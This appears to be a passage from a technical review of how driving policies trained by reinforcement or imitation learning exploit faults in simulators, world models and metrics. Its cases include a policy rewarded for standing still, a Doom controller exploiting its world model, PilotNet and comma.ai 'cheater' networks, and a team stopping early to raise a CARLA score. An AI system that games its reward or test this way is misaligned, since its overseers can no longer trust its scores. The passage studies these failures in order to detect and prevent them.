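RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor fault such as speeding, and equals 1 if the car does nothing wrong. A major fault, such as a collision, ends the episode, and T subtracts one more point if the fault was a collision or a red-light violation. A stationary car earns nothing, whatever the colour of the light, because it completes none of its route.

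The paper gives three principles for this design. The total reward is finite, because a policy can complete at most 100% of a route. The reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, so it contains no hand-written driving rules. Finally, the policy with the highest possible reward also gets the highest possible benchmark score.

The third principle covers only perfect driving, and an imperfect policy still faces odd trade-offs. A crash halfway along the route can lower the score by up to 51 points (half of the route plus the penalty), while a crash with 2% of the route left lowers it by at most 3. CARLA's driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction, does not penalize late crashes less in this way.

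The new reward did worse than Roach's at first. It overtook Roach's only when each training update averaged over a larger batch of simulated moments. The driving scores, out of 100, are averages over five training runs:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The larger batch improved training under the other reward, but with the Roach reward the policy got stuck not driving at all on many routes. Standing still earned it high scores for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth the optimisation and make it more prone to getting stuck this way.

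They also removed a shortcut from the policy's input. The policy had received a map image showing the lane-by-lane route that CARLA's path planner had chosen, and it mostly steered along that route. It changed lanes wherever the planner did, which led to crashes on highways. They then drew the route only inside junctions and gave the policy a wider view. The rate of collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the driving score fell from 41 to 31 because the car now missed turns. Training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with a much larger batch, raised the score to 64. A rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73.

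On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 in log replay and 90.6 in reactive traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. This required changing the reward, because every nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early would get no further reward. CaRL added a small reward for every moment without a major fault. A stationary car can collect this reward too, which brings back a little of the old problem, but the 15-second run limits the total.

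Recorded human drives scored 93.5 in log replay but only 80.3 in reactive traffic, about ten points below CaRL. A recording cannot respond when simulated cars do something new, so this gap does not show that CaRL drives better than the humans. Jaeger and colleagues do not claim that their policy would work in a real car, and they leave that test to future work.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

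The best-known example of a policy exploiting a learned simulator comes from a video game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the shooter Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions and rewarded it for every time step it survived, up to 2,100.

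In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. It could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. Neither works in the real game. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, tuned by an evolutionary search that used no gradients, so this kind of exploitation needs neither a large policy nor a sophisticated algorithm. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which probably helped. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to a game engine's memory.

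Raising the world model's temperature, which makes its predictions more random, made the model harder to exploit. The table gives average survival in time steps.

| Temperature | Inside the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives about 210 steps, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse than chance. The large gap at 0.10 does not show exploitation. At that temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it didn't need to cheat and never learned to dodge, which left it unprepared for the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness that worked much like domain randomisation, but too much of it made the task too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting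 because they could test each controller in the real game. A developer of driving policies would have to run that comparison on the road.

Driving world models tend to leave out crashes, a tendency that *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls "optimistic bias." If the planned path leads into a pedestrian, the model may make the pedestrian disappear, and if it leads onto a lawn, the model may turn the grass into asphalt. In a similar case in *StressDream* (2026), another car vanished just before a collision. After further training on collision data, the same model generated the crash.

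Yan and colleagues tested how this bias affects a policy. They started with DiffusionDrive, a policy trained by imitation that scored 88.1 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark that grades planned paths in recorded scenes for safety, comfort and progress. They then trained it further with RL inside a world model. For each scene, the policy proposed a set of paths, the world model predicted the next three seconds for each, and training favoured the paths with the best predicted outcomes. With a standard world model, this lowered the score to 85.3, even though the training objective included a behaviour-cloning term that held the policy near its starting point.

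They then added artificial failures to the world model's training data. To create them, they took recorded scenes, redirected the car's path off the road, into a wall or into another vehicle, and recalculated how the surroundings would look from the new path. These failures made up a fifth of the training samples. RL in the retrained world model raised the policy's score to 89.1, and further changes to the model and the reward brought it to 89.8.

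The drop to 85.3 does not prove exploitation, since poor feedback can also damage a policy that is not exploiting anything. But adding crashes to the training data reversed the drop, which suggests that the missing crashes caused much of it. The artificial crashes are also flawed, because the other vehicles move exactly as recorded and never brake or swerve to avoid a collision. The scores come from NavSim, which is itself a simulator with traffic that does not react.

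A learned simulator can also be too pessimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared 512 recorded stretches of simulated driving with a world model's predictions for the same actions, and the model predicted too many severe failures such as collisions. A policy trained in such a model would probably drive too cautiously. This model may differ from the optimistic ones because it learned from an RL policy's trial and error rather than from careful human drivers.

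### Faults that nobody has found yet

Longer stop lines, friction limits, better rewards and artificial crashes all repair faults that somebody had already noticed. Randomisation covers a little more, because an engineer can vary friction without knowing its true value, but the engineer still has to think of varying it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this list can never be complete in general. If the set of possible policies is large, an imperfect world model will almost inevitably rank some pair of them in the wrong order. For a weaker definition of exploitation, the paper derives a safe horizon, which is a length of simulated run within which a policy can avoid exploitation. *Dreamer-SAC* offers some practical support for short runs, since predictions of moderate length helped its driving policy while long ones distorted the estimates of future reward.

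Developers can also look for faults before a policy exploits them. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-robot trials do, and testing it with policies that search for its weaknesses. The first check requires real trials of several policies, including bad ones, which are much easier to arrange for a robot arm than for a car in traffic.

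*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach that does not require knowing where the faults are. Its world model was trained on near-expert driving and tends to make false predictions for paths that stray far from it. Of 8,192 candidate paths, the researchers kept only those that ended within 10 metres of the human driver's endpoint lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees in heading. They then selected 256 of these for each scene, spread evenly from small to large sideways deviations. RL chose only among these 256, so the world model was never used to predict the outcomes of the other paths.

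The policy scored 87.7 on a newer version of NavSim, up from 85.1 before RL. Two other ways of generating paths, with the same world model and reward model, reached 86.6 and 87.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those methods' jagged paths, which worsen the world model's hallucinations. The comparison is therefore better evidence for smooth, realistic paths than for the particular limits of 10 metres, 5 metres and 20 degrees. The limits also rule out some good driving. If avoiding a crash requires ending up 6 metres to the side of where the human did, the policy cannot learn this from these paths.

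## Why behaviour cloning stays near human data, and how it drifts

Yang and colleagues limited their policy to paths near the human one because their world model was unreliable elsewhere. Behaviour cloning needs no such limit, because its objective contains no simulated position, image or reward. Shortening every stop line in the simulator, removing friction and rewarding collisions would not change the cloned network.

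A simulator can still influence which clone a team keeps. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) found that clones of the same driver can differ a lot in quality depending on the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If a team trains 20 clones and keeps the one with the best simulator score, that score tends to overstate how well the clone drives, an effect called the optimiser's curse. But picking one of 20 is very weak optimisation compared with an RL run, and all 20 learned from the same recordings.

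In situations like the recorded ones, a cloned policy acts much as the human drivers did. But once the policy is driving, each new situation follows from its own earlier actions, and nothing in the cloning objective keeps those situations close to the recorded ones.

### Ten centimetres off centre

comma.ai illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A human is driving along a straight motorway, exactly in the centre of the lane, and will most likely continue straight ahead. If the car were 10 cm to the left, the human would most likely still continue straight ahead, since hardly anyone bothers to correct 10 cm. A clone that outputs the likeliest human path therefore drives straight in both cases, and its prediction is right in both. But wind, steering lag and rounding errors keep pushing the car sideways, and the clone does nothing to bring it back. *Autonomy*, a post on comma.ai's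 blog, reports that a car driven this way drifts out of its lane, and the company now trains its policies in a simulator instead.

This drift can be slow. In an invented example where random pushes move the car by about 1 cm every tenth of a second, its typical distance from the centre grows with the square root of the number of pushes, reaching 10 cm after ten seconds and 85 cm after twelve minutes. At 85 cm, the edge of a 1.8-metre-wide car is on the line of a 3.5-metre lane. If the driver removed 5% of the offset at every step, the car would stay within about 3 cm of the centre most of the time, however long the drive. Heading errors move the car off course much faster. At 108 km/h, a car that starts in the centre and points half a degree to one side reaches the line in just over three seconds.

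Human drivers must correct small offsets, or they would drift too. Perhaps they steer back in one out of ten moments when they are 10 cm off. A policy that always picks the most likely action would never make these corrections, even though it would match the drivers nine times out of ten. A policy that picks actions with the same probabilities as the drivers would make them, if it had learned those probabilities accurately.

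### What a small error rate can cost

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classical analysis, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, of how much harm a low error rate can do over a whole drive. A drive has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert visits, the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability e.

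Until its first mistake, the clone is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the chance of making that mistake at any given step is at most e. In the worst case, the clone then never finds its way back to familiar situations and pays 1 for every step that remains. A mistake at step t therefore costs up to T − t + 1, and adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; e\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; e\,T^2$$

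One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the length of the aftermath.

A 10-second drive with ten decisions a second has 100 steps. If the clone always stayed in recorded situations and had an error rate of one in 1,000, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive. Under the bound, its extra cost can be as high as 10 per drive, equivalent to one second of the worst possible driving. For a 20-second drive, the bound is 40.

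Mistakes do accumulate this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a model that predicts a sequence using its own previous prediction as input. By his formula, a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 averages about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 when its input is always correct.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an imitation learning algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In each round, an expert labels the situations that the current policy gets into. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new policy on all of them, so the policy learns what to do after its own mistakes.

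The extra cost is now at most about u·e·T, where e is the error rate in the situations the policies themselves reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always get the car back to normal within half a second, u is about 5. The table compares the two bounds for the 10-second drive.

| Error rate e | Clone: e·T² | Corrected on its own situations: u·e·T, with u = 5 |
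|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 5 |

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its policy has to handle a wider range of situations and may therefore have a higher error rate. The advantage also depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake. If a car has just turned into the path of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash. In that case u can be as large as T, and the two bounds are the same.

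Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game where karts can fall off the track. A policy cloned from a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and after fifteen it never did. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck.

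### When the quadratic growth disappears

The bound e·T² takes the error rate as given. In practice, the error rate depends on how much data there is, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this changes the picture. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic objective, the one that driving policies commonly use. If n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| the number of different policies the network could represent, and R the largest possible total cost of a drive, then with probability at least 1 − δ

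$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a cost of up to 1 per step, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T and not to T².

The proof compares whole drives instead of single steps. Until the clone and the expert first disagree, their drives are identical, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. Training on the recordings can therefore control that chance directly, and Foster and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the drives are. The clone loses nothing if the two never disagree, and at most R if they do. The older analysis allowed an error of about 1/n at every step, which adds up to a chance of up to T/n of going wrong somewhere in the drive.

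This result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the network can represent the expert exactly, and that the network uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues met these conditions in their experiments by cloning neural networks with the same architecture as the clone. In a walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the loss. In a toy game where a car dodges obstacles on a grid, longer runs made the clone slightly worse.

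Human drivers vary, so they don't satisfy the first condition. For such experts, the bound shrinks only with the square root of n, so in the worst case drives that are twice as long need four times as many recordings. Foster and colleagues prove that even DAgger-style corrections can't avoid this in general. The number of recordings needed grows linearly with the length of the drive again if no single action can change the outcome much, which is true of most moments on a motorway but not of a left turn across traffic.

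The second condition is just as doubtful, because a driver may have heard a siren or remember yesterday's roadworks, and a network that receives only camera images cannot represent decisions based on either. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, list such missing information among the reasons a network may be unable to match its expert. They prove that cloning can then produce a policy whose error over whole drives is about T times that of the best policy the network could represent, or 100 times for the 10-second drive. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including the usual forms of DAgger.

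Steering angles are continuous, which adds another difficulty. If a human steers by 2.00 degrees and the clone by 2.01, they disagree, and this will happen at practically every step, so Foster and colleagues' argument does not help here. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents a family of control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic clone can grow in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

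The systems in their construction are stable, so disturbances die away if nobody touches the controls, but the clone's own corrections can destabilise them. A steering correction that settles a sluggish vehicle can make a nimble one weave, and recordings of an expert who stays on course contain too little information to tell the two apart. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that cars behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the explosion in error if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

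Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies. One is action chunking, where the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out without using new observations. This prevents errors from growing exponentially only if the system is stable by itself. A car's position in its lane is not, since a car that points half a degree to one side keeps going that way until somebody steers. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that a policy acting on an outdated observation gets the same theoretical benefit, so the benefit may not come from the sequences themselves.

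The other remedy suits steering better. While the expert drives, a machine adds small random disturbances to the controls, and the recording stores the action the expert intended. The data then include recoveries from 10 cm off centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of data collection this way is enough if some of the drives are undisturbed. The expert therefore does not have to correct one policy after another, as in DAgger.

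Developers can also round steering angles to a limited number of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026), the rounding error then grows only polynomially with the length of the drive. This result too assumes stable dynamics, and it also requires a policy that changes smoothly from one situation to the next.

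### Recordings do not show which errors are dangerous

A recording shows what the driver did, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. In the junction example from the beginning, the driver brakes gently for the oncoming car. One clone gives this action a probability of 99% and puts the remaining 1% on braking slightly harder. Another also gives it 99%, but puts the remaining 1% on turning in front of the other car. Both have a loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so behaviour cloning does not favour the first clone over the second.

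The error bounds assume the worst about every mistake. Ross and colleagues point out that in imitation learning we often don't know how bad each mistake is, so the learner minimises a substitute measure. Some problems would become far easier if an expert also stated how much worse each alternative action would be. Foster and colleagues construct examples in which the gain from this information is arbitrarily large when it covers situations the learner has reached itself, but adding it to existing recordings does not help. RL gets similar information from its reward, though the reward is only as reliable as the simulator.

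Dangerous moments are also rare, so they have little effect on an average over all recordings. If one moment in 10,000 calls for emergency braking, a clone that never brakes hard can still be right 99.99% of the time. More data of the same kind does not change that proportion. Codevilla and colleagues collected 100 hours of driving in CARLA from a program that could read the simulator's internal state. They found that adding demonstrations helped less and less, and in unfamiliar environments it sometimes made the clone worse. They attribute this to the data growing faster than its variety.

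### Cues that predict braking but do not cause it

Like RL, a clone optimises an objective, and it can exploit loopholes in its recordings. In the standard example, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking in the next moment very well, so the clone may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

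For example, a driver might stop once in a one-minute recording with ten decisions a second, braking for three seconds. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" would match the driver in 598 of the 600 decisions, missing only those where braking begins and ends. But a clone that follows this rule never stops, because the light comes on only when it brakes, and it brakes only if the light is already on.

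*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a general problem. It found signs of the problem in natural imitation tasks, but tested its remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied a common form in which the policy infers its previous action from past observations and repeats it.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure in CARLA, which they call the inertia problem. A car stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next moment, so their clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and struggled to start again. Roach waited at green lights because it earned reward for standing still, whereas the clones were copying a pattern in the data. To counter the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate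 the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visible causes such as traffic lights. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet, another early driving policy, was trained with the car's past motion randomly hidden from the network.

Despite these remedies, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls such shortcuts an open challenge. Newer policies that include a language model drive better in closed loop, but the paper considers it unclear whether they understand causes or have found shortcuts in the language. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that if a false cue accompanies the right action everywhere in the recorded data, no statistics from that data can distinguish it from a true cause. DAgger can help because the expert will label braking as the correct action when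 the car is rolling towards an obstacle, even though the light is off.

### Which test reveals which failure

When a clone drifts, developers can usually see it fail. In a closed-loop simulation, it leaves the lane, gets stuck against an obstacle or never moves off after stopping at a red light. The simulator does not have to be very accurate to show these failures, and the clone never had a chance to adapt to the simulator's faults. A policy that exploits the simulator does well in the same test because the test contains the faults it learned to use.

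Open-loop tests can miss these faults. They typically measure the distance between the policy's planned path and the human's path, then move on to the next recorded moment. A clone that goes straight ahead from 10 cm off centre scores almost perfectly, and so does one that relies on the brake light. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes low open-loop error combined with poor closed-loop driving as typical of policies that rely on false cues. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing* adds that the usual distance scores hardly change when a policy receives no information about its surroundings, since the car's own speed and motion predict most of its path.

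Open-loop scores give some indication of how well a policy drives in closed loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five policies in both open and closed loop. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst in closed loop. But VAD had the smallest open-loop error, averaging 0.89 metres, while UniAD drove best in closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that scores which include safety, such as NavSim's, tend to agree better with closed-loop results than distance errors alone do, though they still sometimes rank policies in the wrong order.

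The two kinds of policy therefore tend to pass and fail different tests:

| Policy | Open-loop comparison with humans | Closed-loop simulation | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting clone | good | poor | poor |
| RL policy that exploits the simulator | often poor | good | poor |

The entry "often poor" is inferred rather than measured. A car that drives around a stop line in the oncoming lane is far from any human path, so comparing it with recordings of humans at red lights should expose it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that this comparison also penalises good driving that differs from what the human did. The survey recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one in closed loop with reactive traffic.

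A closed-loop test can also miss drift. In the motorway example, the car was only 10 cm off centre after ten seconds, the length of Lu and colleagues' simulated runs, and it might not drift at all in a simulator without wind or steering lag. Conversely, a clone trained on real camera images may drive badly in a simulator because the rendered images differ from those it was trained on, even if it would have managed on the road.

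## When imitation learning exploits a simulator too

Developers usually correct drift by training the cloned policy on situations where the car is off course. Recordings of good drivers contain few of these, so companies generate them in a simulator. The policy still learns by supervision, with a human path as the right answer and no reward, but both NVIDIA and comma.ai found that their networks had learned to exploit the simulator. In one respect these cases are better documented than the ones from RL, because both companies had cars on real roads and could see that good simulator results did not carry over.

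### Leaning lamp posts

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that keeps a car in its lane using a single front camera. To teach it to recover, the team altered recorded images so that the car seemed off to one side or pointing at an angle, and paired each image with a path back. The alteration assumes the world is flat. Everything below the horizon slides sideways, nearby things the most, and everything above it stays still. This works for the road surface, but the foot of a lamp post moves while its top does not, so the post leans.

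The direction and size of the lean show how far the altered view is from the path of the human who made the recording. That path was also the training target, so a network could infer the target from the lean without using the lane.

NVIDIA tested its networks in a simulator, the Augmented Resimulator, which altered recorded images in the same way. The main score was the average distance between failures, such as a wheel touching the lane boundary. At first, this score was a good predictor of how well the car drove on real roads. In mid-2019 the score was still rising, but the car had become less stable on real roads.

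The first clue came when some recordings of lane changes were accidentally included in the simulator tests, and networks trained only to stay in lane performed the lane changes perfectly. They were steering towards the path where the images showed no distortion, which was the path the human had driven. On a real road the posts are upright wherever the car is, so this cue always indicates that the car is already in the right place. The problem also appeared with synthetic images of a flat world, so it did not depend on visible objects. The team suspects that the networks were, in that case, using differences between pixels that are too subtle for people to see.

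### The same road driven twice

To measure the effect, the team recorded the same lane of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once with the human driving near its left edge and once near its right edge, then ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that relies on the lane markings should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that relies on the distortion follows the human to the left in one run and to the right in the other.

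The team calls this "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and scores it as

$$\text{MAPA} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{y_{HR}}\right|\times 100\%$$

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, with left counted as positive, and ȳ is the average of the two. The human's average distances are y_HL and y_HR. Suppose the human drove 1 metre left of centre on the left-hand recording and 1 metre right on the right-hand one, and the network drove 0.5 metres left and 0.5 metres right. Then ȳ is 0 and the score is ½(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%.

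When the human's two offsets are equal and opposite, as here, the score is the gap between the network's two paths divided by the gap between the human's. A network that copies the human exactly scores 100%, and one that always drives 30 cm too far left scores 0% because subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias. A low score therefore shows only that the distortion has little effect on the network's path, not that the network drives well.

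Networks that had learned from human paths and been tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. The team then changed the training target from the human's path to the centre of the lane, which people had labelled in the recordings. Human drivers typically stray about 20 cm from the centre, so an undistorted view no longer means the car is on target, and a network that relies only on the distortion will be off by about that much. The new networks scored below 5% and drove very well on the road. The team also records with several cameras, typically three, and picks one at random for each training example, so that the same offset appears with different distortions.

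### Engineers as the optimiser

The PilotNet engineers tried to maximise the simulator score by adding data, adjusting the architecture and changing how they sampled training examples, though no network was trained to maximise it. Bojarski and colleagues call their own work "human-engineered gradient descent".

Picking the best of 20 clones is weak optimisation, but it was repeated over successive versions. The training images also contained the same distortions as the simulator, which selection could exploit. Newer networks beat older ones in the simulator but drove worse on the road, which meets the two-policy test for simulator exploitation.

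Engineers can also exploit a score without changing the policy at all. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, entered an imitation-trained policy in a CARLA competition. Because every infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty factor, a car on a long route can lose more from further infractions than it gains from further progress. If I is the average penalty factor per kilometre, L the length of the route and x the completed fraction, the expected score is roughly

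$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

The driving score peaks at a distance of 1/ln(1/I) kilometres. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their policy, so the best stopping point was about 1.2 km into a 10 km route. They made the car stop after 1.5 km. On the public validation routes, the share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%, while the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The fault is in the metric, not CARLA's model of the road, so this is closer to reward misspecification. They disclosed the trick and proposed replacing the score with 100·x·I, which always favours driving on.

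### The cheaters at comma.ai

In 2021, comma.ai began shipping models that steered without detecting lane lines. It trained them in a simulator that warped recorded video, much as NVIDIA's did. Noise pushed the simulated car off course, and the model learned to predict the human's path from there. Early versions, which comma.ai called "cheaters", drove well in the simulator but not on the road. Real images had no warping, so the models always predicted that the car was on the ideal path and never corrected a mistake.

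NVIDIA had changed the target, but comma.ai restricted what the policy could see. It first trained a vision network to predict the human's path from unaltered recordings, with a penalty on the amount of information in its output. The usual form of such a penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The network turns an image x into a list of numbers z, drawn from the distribution q(z|x), while p(z) is a fixed distribution that is the same for every image. The KL divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). It is zero if z reveals nothing about the image, and every detail that z preserves makes it larger. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

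Unaltered recordings contain no warping, so including information about warping in z would increase the penalty without helping to predict the path. comma.ai then froze the vision network and trained a separate policy in the simulator, with z as its only input. Without the penalty, z had still contained information about how the image was warped. Too low a penalty weight leaves that information in z, while too high a weight also removes details of the road.

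The company's later simulator used image reprojection, which doesn't assume a flat road, but its flaws still showed how far the car had strayed. After finding that policies exploited this, Goff and colleagues limited the information passed to the policy to roughly 700 bits. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes about 786,000 bits.

With that limit in place, policies trained in a simulator drove better than one trained only on recordings. The recordings-only policy passed 5 of 24 lane-centre tests and 8 of 20 lane-change tests. A policy trained with image reprojection passed every test of both kinds, and one trained in a learned world model failed only a single lane-change test. Yet the recordings-only policy had the lowest error when predicting human paths, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, so choosing by that error alone would have selected the policy that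 passed the fewest driving tests.

Goff and colleagues also recorded real-world trips by 500 users of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, and how much of the time they had the system engaged. Engagement shows whether people are willing to leave the system on, and they would soon become less willing if the policy never corrected its mistakes. It is a weak measure of safety, because a supervising driver can prevent the worst outcomes.

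Restricting information also had a drawback. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), improving the policy always risked more cheating, which limited the changes the company could make. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), a world model already supplied the correct actions during training, but the images still came from reprojection. Version 0.11 takes both from a world model. comma.ai predicts that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than its simulator, which has two billion parameters in this version.

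Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller is a counterexample to that rule as stated, since it was far smaller than the world model it exploited. But it was trained to maximise survival time, whereas comma.ai's policy learns to match the actions that the world model outputs. If the new policies turn out not to exploit the simulator, the training target may explain this better than the difference in size. The evidence for the new simulator in the notes consists of measurements of image quality, demonstrations of recovery and figures on how often people choose Experimental mode, in which the model also controls the car's speed. A test like NVIDIA's pair of drives would be more direct evidence.

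### Clones trained on simulated drives

A plain clone can also pick up a simulator's quirks if it learns from recordings made there. Many policies for CARLA learn from a program that drives in CARLA. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, investigated why such clones drifted so little. The clones received target points along the route, about 30 metres apart and exactly in the centre of the lane. When they went off course, they steered straight for the nearest point, which put them back in the lane. A clone completed 84% of its routes on average with these points, compared with 56% when it received simple commands such as "turn right" instead.

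The same shortcut fails when the next point lies beyond a bend, because the car cuts the corner into the opposite lane. It also depends on map points as accurate as CARLA's. A different network design that kept more information about the road layout raised route completion to 93% and halved collisions with stationary objects.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found more shortcuts by moving objects and watching how a clone's plan changed. The program the clone had learned from pulls out around roadworks only when the oncoming lane is clear, so the clone treated its own angle as a sign that the lane was clear. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal even with oncoming traffic in the way. The clone also reacted to the traffic cones at roadworks but not to the warning sign in front of them, and when the researchers removed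 the cones, it planned to drive into the obstacle.

In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the clone. CARLA always arranges the parked cars there the same way, so the clone recognised the scene and braked before any of them moved. CARLA times the pull-out by the clone's speed, so braking early delayed it. The clone was then closer to the parked car than it had ever been in training, and it accelerated and crashed.

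Most of these shortcuts lower the clone's score in CARLA, so they are not strictly simulator exploitation. They resemble the dashboard-light problem, except that a simulator's repetitive scenes and rule-based driver make false cues unusually reliable. The target points come closer to exploitation because they raise the score with help that a real car may not have.

### From cloning to reinforcement learning in four steps

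Imitation learning and RL differ by degrees in how much of the simulator they use during training. In each row of the table, the policy can exploit everything it could in the rows above, plus something more.

| What the simulator supplies | Typical method | What the policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cloning of real drives | Only false cues in the recordings |
| Images | Cloning with warped images | Visual traces of the warping |
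| Visited situations | DAgger, adversarial imitation | Ways of reaching easier situations; flaws in a learned score |
| Situations and reward | RL | Any error in physics, traffic or rule checks that raises the return |

The third row covers methods with very different risks. In DAgger, the expert's label for each situation is the same however the policy got there. According to *OPTED*, RL optimises the return over the situations the policy reaches, while DAgger minimises an imitation loss over them. DAgger does not reward the policy for reaching situations where the expert's label is easy to predict.

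Imitation learning can also exploit a simulator if training calculates how each action affects later losses through the simulator. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, trained networks to predict a car's path repeatedly as it moved. When they let training signals pass back through the simulated movement, a network could reduce its later errors by changing an earlier prediction to put the car somewhere easier to predict from. They suspect that networks learned to do this instead of learning to recover. Such a network had its fewest collisions when it replanned at exactly the interval used in training. Blocking those signals removed most of the dependence on that interval. It also reduced collisions by up to 35% and driving off the road by up to 67% compared with ordinary open-loop training.

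Adversarial imitation doesn't need labels. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human driving from the policy's driving, and the policy is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its driving for a human's. Kuefler and colleagues trained driving policies this way, and Lu and colleagues compare their own method with a variant called MGAIL. If the discriminator relies on an irrelevant detail to tell the policy's driving from a human's, the policy is rewarded for matching that detail. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy can end up in situations that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) trains the discriminator not to distinguish observations that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as those from random movements in the expert's setting and in the policy's.

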